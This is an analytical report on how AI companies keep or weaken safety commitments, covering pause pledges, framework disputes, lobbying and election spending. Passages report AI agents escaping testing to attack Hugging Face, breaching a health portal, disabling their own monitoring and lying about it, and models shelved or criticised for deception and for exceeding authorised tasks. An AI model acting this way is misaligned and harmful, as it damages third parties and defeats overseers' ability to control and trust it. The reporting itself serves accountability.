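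After US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before, but the original pledge was to give part of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 to a single research problem. The later version covers everything that OpenAI counts as safety, which could include work that the company would have to do anyway to sell ChatGPT, such as filtering harmful requests.

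The new version could still give safety more computing power. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the total, whereas the amount promised under the new version would grow with the company. But OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it uses for safety or what it counts toward that figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept either version. If the original promise still applies, OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet it. The best evidence that it broke its promise in the first year comes from people who worked there, and the company has released no figures that would contradict them.

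### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports, including the results of safety tests, for all significant new public releases. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it said too little about dangerous capabilities for anyone to judge the model's safety. Google later added more detail.

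In early April, Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model.

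Google's defence has some merit, because the White House commitments set no deadline for a report and nobody has shown that Google skipped the tests. But Google's own "experimental" label does little to excuse the delay, because the promise covered public releases and the public was already using the model. Google kept its promise late, and for three weeks users and outside researchers had to trust that the model was safe.

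### Does cost explain which promises companies keep?

If companies break safety promises only because of the expense, they should keep the inexpensive ones. The individual indicators in Wang and colleagues' study can be used to check this.

| What the company promised to do | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
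| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Report the results of tests for severe risks | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Share non-public information on risks with government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Cost explains some of this. A company can join a forum by filling in a form, whereas testing a model for everything from biological weapons to self-replication takes experts, time and computing power. Similarly, all 12 Seoul frameworks describe how the company will update the framework, which costs almost nothing, but only eight specify when it would halt development, which could cost billions.

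Yet companies also did badly on some promises that cost little. None received a passing score for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI came close with a joint $2 million fund for AI education, a trivial sum for either company, but the researchers failed it because its stated aim covered AI's capabilities and left out its limits and effects. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, although such rewards are cheap and common in the software industry. Meanwhile, most companies whose models make images did the engineering work needed to mark those images as AI-generated. Marking helps protect a company from embarrassment over an untraceable fake, and several companies shared the work through a common industry standard.

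Whether a company keeps a safety promise seems to depend at least as much on what it gains as on what it spends. Once a company has run its tests, publishing a safety result takes about as much work as publishing a capability score. All 16 companies reported capabilities, which help to sell a model, but only five reported tests for severe risks, whose results might put customers off or give a regulator a reason to act. Google's delay in publishing Gemini's model card fits this pattern. Writing the card takes little work, but waiting for it would have held up the launch.

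Promises to publish may look better kept than others partly because outsiders can easily see a published report and can seldom see a briefing to officials. But secrecy cannot explain the gap between capability reports and safety reports, because companies had promised to publish both. It also cannot explain why a third of the published frameworks do not say when the company would halt development. Companies most reliably keep promises to join organisations and describe their products, and least reliably keep those that would give somebody else a reason to delay a release.

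## What do companies do when safety becomes costly?

A pause commitment is the most expensive promise an AI company can make. The company agrees not to develop or release a model until stated safeguards are ready, so it may have to hold back a finished model while rivals sell theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published some version of this promise by February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or abandoned it by the summer of 2026.

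### Four promises to pause

Anthropic made the first of these promises in September 2023, in its original safety framework. PC Gamer quotes the text, which required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The promise covered release as well as training, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In October 2024 Anthropic restated it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

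Anthropic dropped that rule on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists what the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. The most demanding safeguards are on the second list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

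Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clearly leads its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. It makes no promise to wait in a close race if even one rival lacks strong safeguards, which is where the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts the most danger.

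OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to check first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

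Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That same month, Meta promised in its own framework to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that have since backed away from such commitments.

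### Is it worse to stop alone?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping alone. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had contributed.

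The argument against stopping alone is serious, because everybody may be worse off if a less careful company overtakes the one that pauses. But that depends on how long the pause would last and how much ground the company would lose, and Anthropic estimated neither. It also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it.

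Anthropic followed the old policy while the cost was manageable. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that its model was dangerous enough to need them, and it later called the cost reasonable. That same month it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. In its list of past versions, Anthropic (2026) calls this change a minor revision.

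On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to explain how it was handling the risk of a misbehaving model, which it did anyway, and would not have forced a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that set the threshold.

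Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He does not believe that Anthropic gave in, but he is an insider describing the bias that the incentive argument predicts.

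Anthropic reduced that pressure by reducing the consequences of a bad result. It could instead have let somebody else judge the result, and it has taken small steps toward doing so. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Outsiders therefore learn more than they did under the old policy, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the result is bad.

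Anthropic still promises a minimum set of safeguards whatever its rivals do, so Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, overstates its position when he says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Other critics say that Anthropic broke its word, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, attributes this view to many people who follow the company closely. Anthropic did not break a rule, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people were wrong to rely on the promise to hold when it became expensive. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024, based on the companies' finances, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

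### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A company can also keep its framework and dispute what the framework requires. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first whose hacking ability it rated "high". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, the advocacy group Gallagher writes for, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. California had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January, so the group was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

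*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied the violation and called its framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks without help. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

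OpenAI was cautious in some ways. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company gave the model the "high" rating despite having no definitive evidence that the model deserved it. OpenAI also monitored use of the model automatically and reserved advanced capabilities for people it trusted, according to Fortune (2026). Those measures mainly protect against misuse by people, while the disputed safeguards protect against a model that misbehaves on its own.

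If OpenAI thought its rule was unclear, it could have clarified the rule before it had a model to sell. Instead, it published its interpretation in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, and that interpretation allowed the launch. OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding tools, so waiting for new safeguards could have lost it customers. There is no public evidence that the model did what the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

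California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no regulator has publicly ruled on the dispute. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes further accusations that the Midas Project made in September. In May OpenAI had published a second framework to comply with the law, and promised in it to rate every new model on four risks, including loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. It said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to the tests it had published under its older framework. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no category for loss of control.

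Gallagher describes comparable disputes at two other companies. On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, more than doubling Gemini 3 Pro's score on a hard reasoning test. Google had promised new safety tests after any material increase in performance. When asked about them, it first said that its tests of the older model applied, and later said it had run additional ones. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Making such accusations is the regular work of Gallagher's organisation, but in both cases the company argued that its rule did not cover the product it wanted to release.

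### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had done it, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Months earlier, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a 29 September report in *The New York Times*, which saw messages about the matter. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story, in which the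 employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

The agents' earlier behavior had also given some warning. They hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI disclosed this decision in a technical report in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

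The decision of 27 June may have been an honest mistake. People who respond to alerts see many false alarms, and this alert looks more serious now than it could have then. The executives' reported answer to the two employees is stronger evidence for the incentive argument, because they gave the release date as their reason. Hindsight affects this evidence too, since people rarely write about warnings that turn out to be wrong.

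Ignoring the warnings was not even profitable, because better monitoring or a halt to one test would probably have cost OpenAI much less than the attack did. On 28 July Altman said that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in August and sued in November. A profit-maximising company with good information would have listened to its employees. Executives with a deadline had to weigh a certain delay against a possible accident, and they seem to have given the accident too little weight even for the company's own interests.

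In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice blames OpenAI's culture and accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about how closely it watched its tests. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

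OpenAI gave something up by pausing training, but the company was still in a hurry. That same week, Altman was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of the latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Calvin asked OpenAI whether the model behind the attack had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. He told Fortune (2026) that the company's framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" when it released the model in early September, and sold it with safeguards.

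### Two models that companies held back

A company can hold back a model without having promised to. In April 2026, less than ten weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic declined to put its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It said the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

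Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to advertise the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. Anthropic therefore had a safety reason, even if it also welcomed the publicity.

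It is hard to say what the decision cost Anthropic. The company gave up general sales of its best model, Mythos, for about two months. Its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, which covered most of that time, but it might have grown faster with Mythos on sale. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be careful. If a customer had used the model to rob a bank, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably new laws. On 9 June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Waiting for safeguards before release is roughly how a pause commitment is supposed to work, though Anthropic alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

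Freely downloadable models are only months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so a two-month head start gives defenders time to fix some flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Anthropic could not have protected defenders for much longer by waiting, because someone else would have released a similar model.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will give something up for safety. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic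 had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the news, so OpenAI gave up the release at a time of close competition.

OpenAI still had other models to sell, however. It had released three GPT-6 models in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its schedule lasted only weeks. Businesses would also be reluctant to buy an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had legal reasons for caution too, since California had been investigating it for weeks. The state served a subpoena at about the time the news came out, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). If GPT-6.1 had then attacked someone, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had released a model that failed the company's own tests.

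Outsiders could check more about Anthropic's decision than about OpenAI's. Organisations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos and see whether Anthropic had described it fairly. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of GPT-6.1, although a company has little reason to invent a failed test of its own product.

### Publishing embarrassing incidents

Safety can also require a company to admit what went wrong, even when that makes it look bad. After the attack on Hugging Face, executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). It published the report about a month later, including the unflattering account of 27 June. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described agents that had taken routine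 instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

These admissions were useful to OpenAI's critics, its rivals and the lawyers preparing to sue it. They also help other developers, who can look for the same behaviour in their own models. But OpenAI made most of them under pressure, when Hugging Face had already made the attack public and California was asking questions. Some also came late. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

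The disclosures were also incomplete. California says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, about four times the number of cases it had published by mid-October. OpenAI may have thought some of the other incidents too minor to publish. But the state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state regards this as obstruction. When a company chooses which incidents to publish, it can mislead the public about how often they happen, even if it is candid about each one.

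### Comparing the cases

| Decision | What restraint cost, or would have cost | What outsiders could see | Other reasons for restraint | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | Nothing yet, but possibly a long delay later | The old and new policies | Its reputation for safety | The promise lasted 29 months |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Time in the race for coding customers | Its framework and safety report | Possible fines | No delay |
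| OpenAI carries on testing despite warnings (before July 2026) | A later release | Almost nothing until the attack | Avoiding lawsuits | None until the training pause in July |
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Two months of general sales | The model itself, for selected organisations | Publicity, and fear of lawsuits | About two months |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | A planned October release | OpenAI's explanation and press reports | A state investigation, and wary customers | A matter of weeks, until GPT-6.2 |
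| OpenAI publishes its agents' misbehaviour (summer and autumn 2026) | Embarrassment, and evidence for lawsuits | 19 cases by mid-October | The attack was already public | Still publishing in late October |

The even split between cases with and without restraint doesn't show how companies usually behave, because outsiders hear only about unusual decisions. Suppose companies had faced 30 choices like these and cut corners in 27. If they announced all three cases of restraint and journalists discovered three of the other 27, the public would see three of each. The public would see the same if companies had been careful 27 times but announced only three of those cases, and journalists had discovered all three lapses.

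A few cases are enough to show that incentives do not make it impossible for an AI company to give up a release for safety. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 in October. But the cases do not show that a company would accept a large loss. Both models stayed off general sale for only weeks, and both companies had other strong models to sell in the meantime. Only the promise to pause might have required a long and expensive halt, and Anthropic withdrew it before finding out what it would cost.

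OpenAI's behaviour also seems to have changed after July. In February, it interpreted an unclear point in its own rules in a way that allowed a launch, and its executives reportedly put a release date ahead of better monitoring. In September, it cancelled a launch because of a failed test. Its managers may have learned something about the danger from the attack, but the attack also brought investigators, angry customers and the threat of a lawsuit, all of which made another accident more expensive. Those pressures cannot explain why Anthropic held back Mythos in April, before they began.

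## How do companies try to shape the rules?

A company that dislikes a safety rule can dispute its meaning, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. It can also try to influence the rule earlier, while legislators are still writing it. Most of this activity is legal, and some of it improves the rules.

### How ordinary participation turns into capture

Suppose a state senator drafts a bill that makes AI companies report every loss of control over a model. Three companies tell her staff, correctly, that the phrase would cover thousands of harmless glitches a week. They suggest limiting reports to incidents that injure someone outside the company. This solves the problem they described, but it also exempts cases where a model escapes and the company catches it before it does any damage, the kind of near miss a regulator would most want to know about. A researcher with no stake in the bill might point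 this out, but none is at the meeting, so the staff accept the wording. If this happens to thirty other clauses, the companies will have written much of the law without lying or paying a bribe.

Companies turn up to such meetings more often than anyone else because each has more at stake. If a rule would cost three companies $1 billion and spare the American public $3 billion in harm, each company would lose over $300 million, while each American would gain about $9. The companies will hire lobbyists, and most Americans will never hear of the rule. In 1971 the economist George Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Stigler's theory to AI and argues that regulatory capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all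 of which is true of frontier AI.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. These were the channels that the experts named most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it |
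|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Arguing for or against particular measures | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' admiration for the industry | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing how journalists cover AI | 7 |

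Altman's first appearance before the US Senate, in May 2023, involved at least two of these channels. He proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful models, which helped put licensing on the agenda. Senator John Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency, a question senators rarely ask the head of a company that the agency would regulate. Altman replied that he loved his current job.

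Funding research is a slower way to shape the rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) points out that large technology companies sponsor the leading academic conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one that published the paper. Researchers who hope for a grant may choose subjects that are less awkward for the sponsor, so a sponsor can benefit without interfering with anyone's findings.

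A company can control information by withholding it or by sending too much of it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called the second tactic "information capture" in 2010. An agency that receives 10,000 pages of technical comments has to read them all, and a charity with two staff members cannot check them.

People who move between companies and governments take their contacts and opinions with them. For example, Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, later became an adviser to Mistral, the country's leading AI company, and a shareholder in it.

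### What interviews and news reports can establish

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried most that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. For example, a law might guard carefully against biological weapons but ignore discrimination in hiring.

Interviews are a good way to learn about influence that leaves no public record, such as a minister's admiration for a famous founder, but a poor way to measure it. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, so experts often think of it, but advocacy might still change more laws. The study also came out in October 2024, before most of the American contests over AI law.

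Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as an official who owns shares in a regulated company), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles through their own reading. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered the months around three AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The researchers sampled these from 181 Reuters articles with relevant titles, which they had picked out of 24,629 search results.

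Two people read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of capture mechanisms, found in 89 of the 100 articles. About half of the articles also contained an argument justifying the conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

Before their discussions, the readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. For example, one reader classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, while the other did not. The readers settled such disagreements through discussion for the final data, but another pair might have settled them differently.

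The selection of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts collected but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Companies may lobby constantly without Reuters reporting it, since routine meetings are not news, or the experts may have collected articles about lobbying because it interested them. Either way, nobody can use these figures to estimate how common lobbying is.

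The list is also broad enough to include breaking privacy law, exaggerating what a product can do and complaining of unfair treatment. These may all be bad, but a company that breaks a law has not captured the people who wrote it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Their recommendation that policymakers treat capture as an emergency therefore depends on other evidence.

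Better evidence would come from comparing draft rules with final ones to see whose requests officials granted. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), using more than 30 American federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted, with no such tendency for other groups. This method cannot rule out that businesses made better arguments, and it misses rules that an agency never proposed. There are still few AI laws, and nobody has done a comparable study of them, but the main contests have left a record of who asked for what.

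### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and barely covered general-purpose models. In 2022, as members of the European Parliament and national governments considered adding these models to the Act, OpenAI gave EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. *Time* magazine obtained and published the paper in June 2023, and found that the text Parliament had just approved contained several of the changes OpenAI wanted. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

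OpenAI was lobbying for lighter duties while Altman was becoming the industry's best-known advocate of regulation. In May 2023 he toured several capitals and called for global rules. In London he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it wanted rules for future models that might be dangerous, not for GPT-3, which wasn't. But the rules it wanted would have cost it nothing yet, while the rules it argued against would have applied to a product it was already selling.

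European companies went further. Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that these developers follow their own codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The final Act still imposes duties on them, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The companies did get some exemptions for models that anyone can download, which were Mistral's speciality. The French and German governments also wanted strong AI companies of their own, so they might have taken the same position without any lobbying.

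Companies kept lobbying after the law had passed. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that drafters, with industry taking part, weakened the Act's code of practice at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went beyond the Act.

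In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. Lobbying was not the only possible reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies needed for compliance were also late. The proposal left the duties of frontier developers largely unchanged. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, put the digital industry's spending on lobbying the EU that year at €151 million, a figure that covers all technology laws.

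### California's two bills

The disagreement between companies was clearer in California. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut down a model they controlled, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued developers whose negligence led to a disaster.

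OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would have had to comply with it. Anthropic helped both to weaken the bill and to improve its chances of becoming law. It first asked legislators to drop a planned new agency and to focus on punishing companies after a disaster instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand. Legislators made many of these changes, and in August Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

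OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it when "actual regulation is on the table". More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, so some companies' official positions did not represent everyone who worked there.

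Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The companies wanted the veto but did not necessarily cause it. Several members of Congress from Newsom's own party had also asked for a veto, as had academics who feared the bill would harm open research.

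Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before it became law. OpenAI did not formally oppose it, but asked Newsom to let companies comply by signing the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. One version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. Most leading companies could accept the final law because they had already published safety frameworks.

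A more serious accusation against OpenAI came from Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. He said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages about the bill and about the company. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Musk was secretly funding its critics, since Encode had supported Musk's side in his lawsuit. Encode denied taking money from him. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not look good. OpenAI may have had a legitimate legal reason to ask who paid for Encode's brief in the lawsuit, but messages about a state bill had little to do with that. Paying a lawyer to answer such demands also leaves a small group with less money for lobbying.

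### Overriding the states

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of hundreds of proposed state laws. In return, companies would voluntarily share their models with the federal government. If OpenAI opposed state bills because it wanted a national law instead, it should have supported a binding one, but this proposal would have replaced binding state rules with a voluntary arrangement. Altman had also moved away from binding rules. He proposed licences for powerful models in 2023, but told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

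Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to agree. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* and called for a national transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had defended the states' power to make laws, as had children's charities and musicians. The companies that wanted the ban were far richer than its opponents and had allies in the White House, so money does not guarantee success.

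Supporters failed to get a similar ban into a defence bill at the end of 2025. In an executive order, President Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal a state's law, and SB 53 came into force three weeks later, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state regulation of AI.

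Technology companies also disagree about what should replace state laws. Meta and Nvidia, for instance, have opposed the federally backed standards body that several leading labs want.

### Money in the 2026 elections

After the Senate vote, supporters of a national override tried to change who sat in Congress. They used super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them.

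Leading the Future, the largest of these networks, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a connected nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because money given for one purpose can free up a group's other money for elections.

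AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. That is less than 1% of the nearly $12 billion that the elections cost, according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of more than $180 million. That figure includes all the money that AI companies and their leaders gave to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, whether or not the groups had spent it.

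Some of this money is hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. The two networks together spent more than $20 million for and against him. Sataua gives the figures for that race and for some of the closest ones in November:

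| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, with a pro-data-centre committee | – | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
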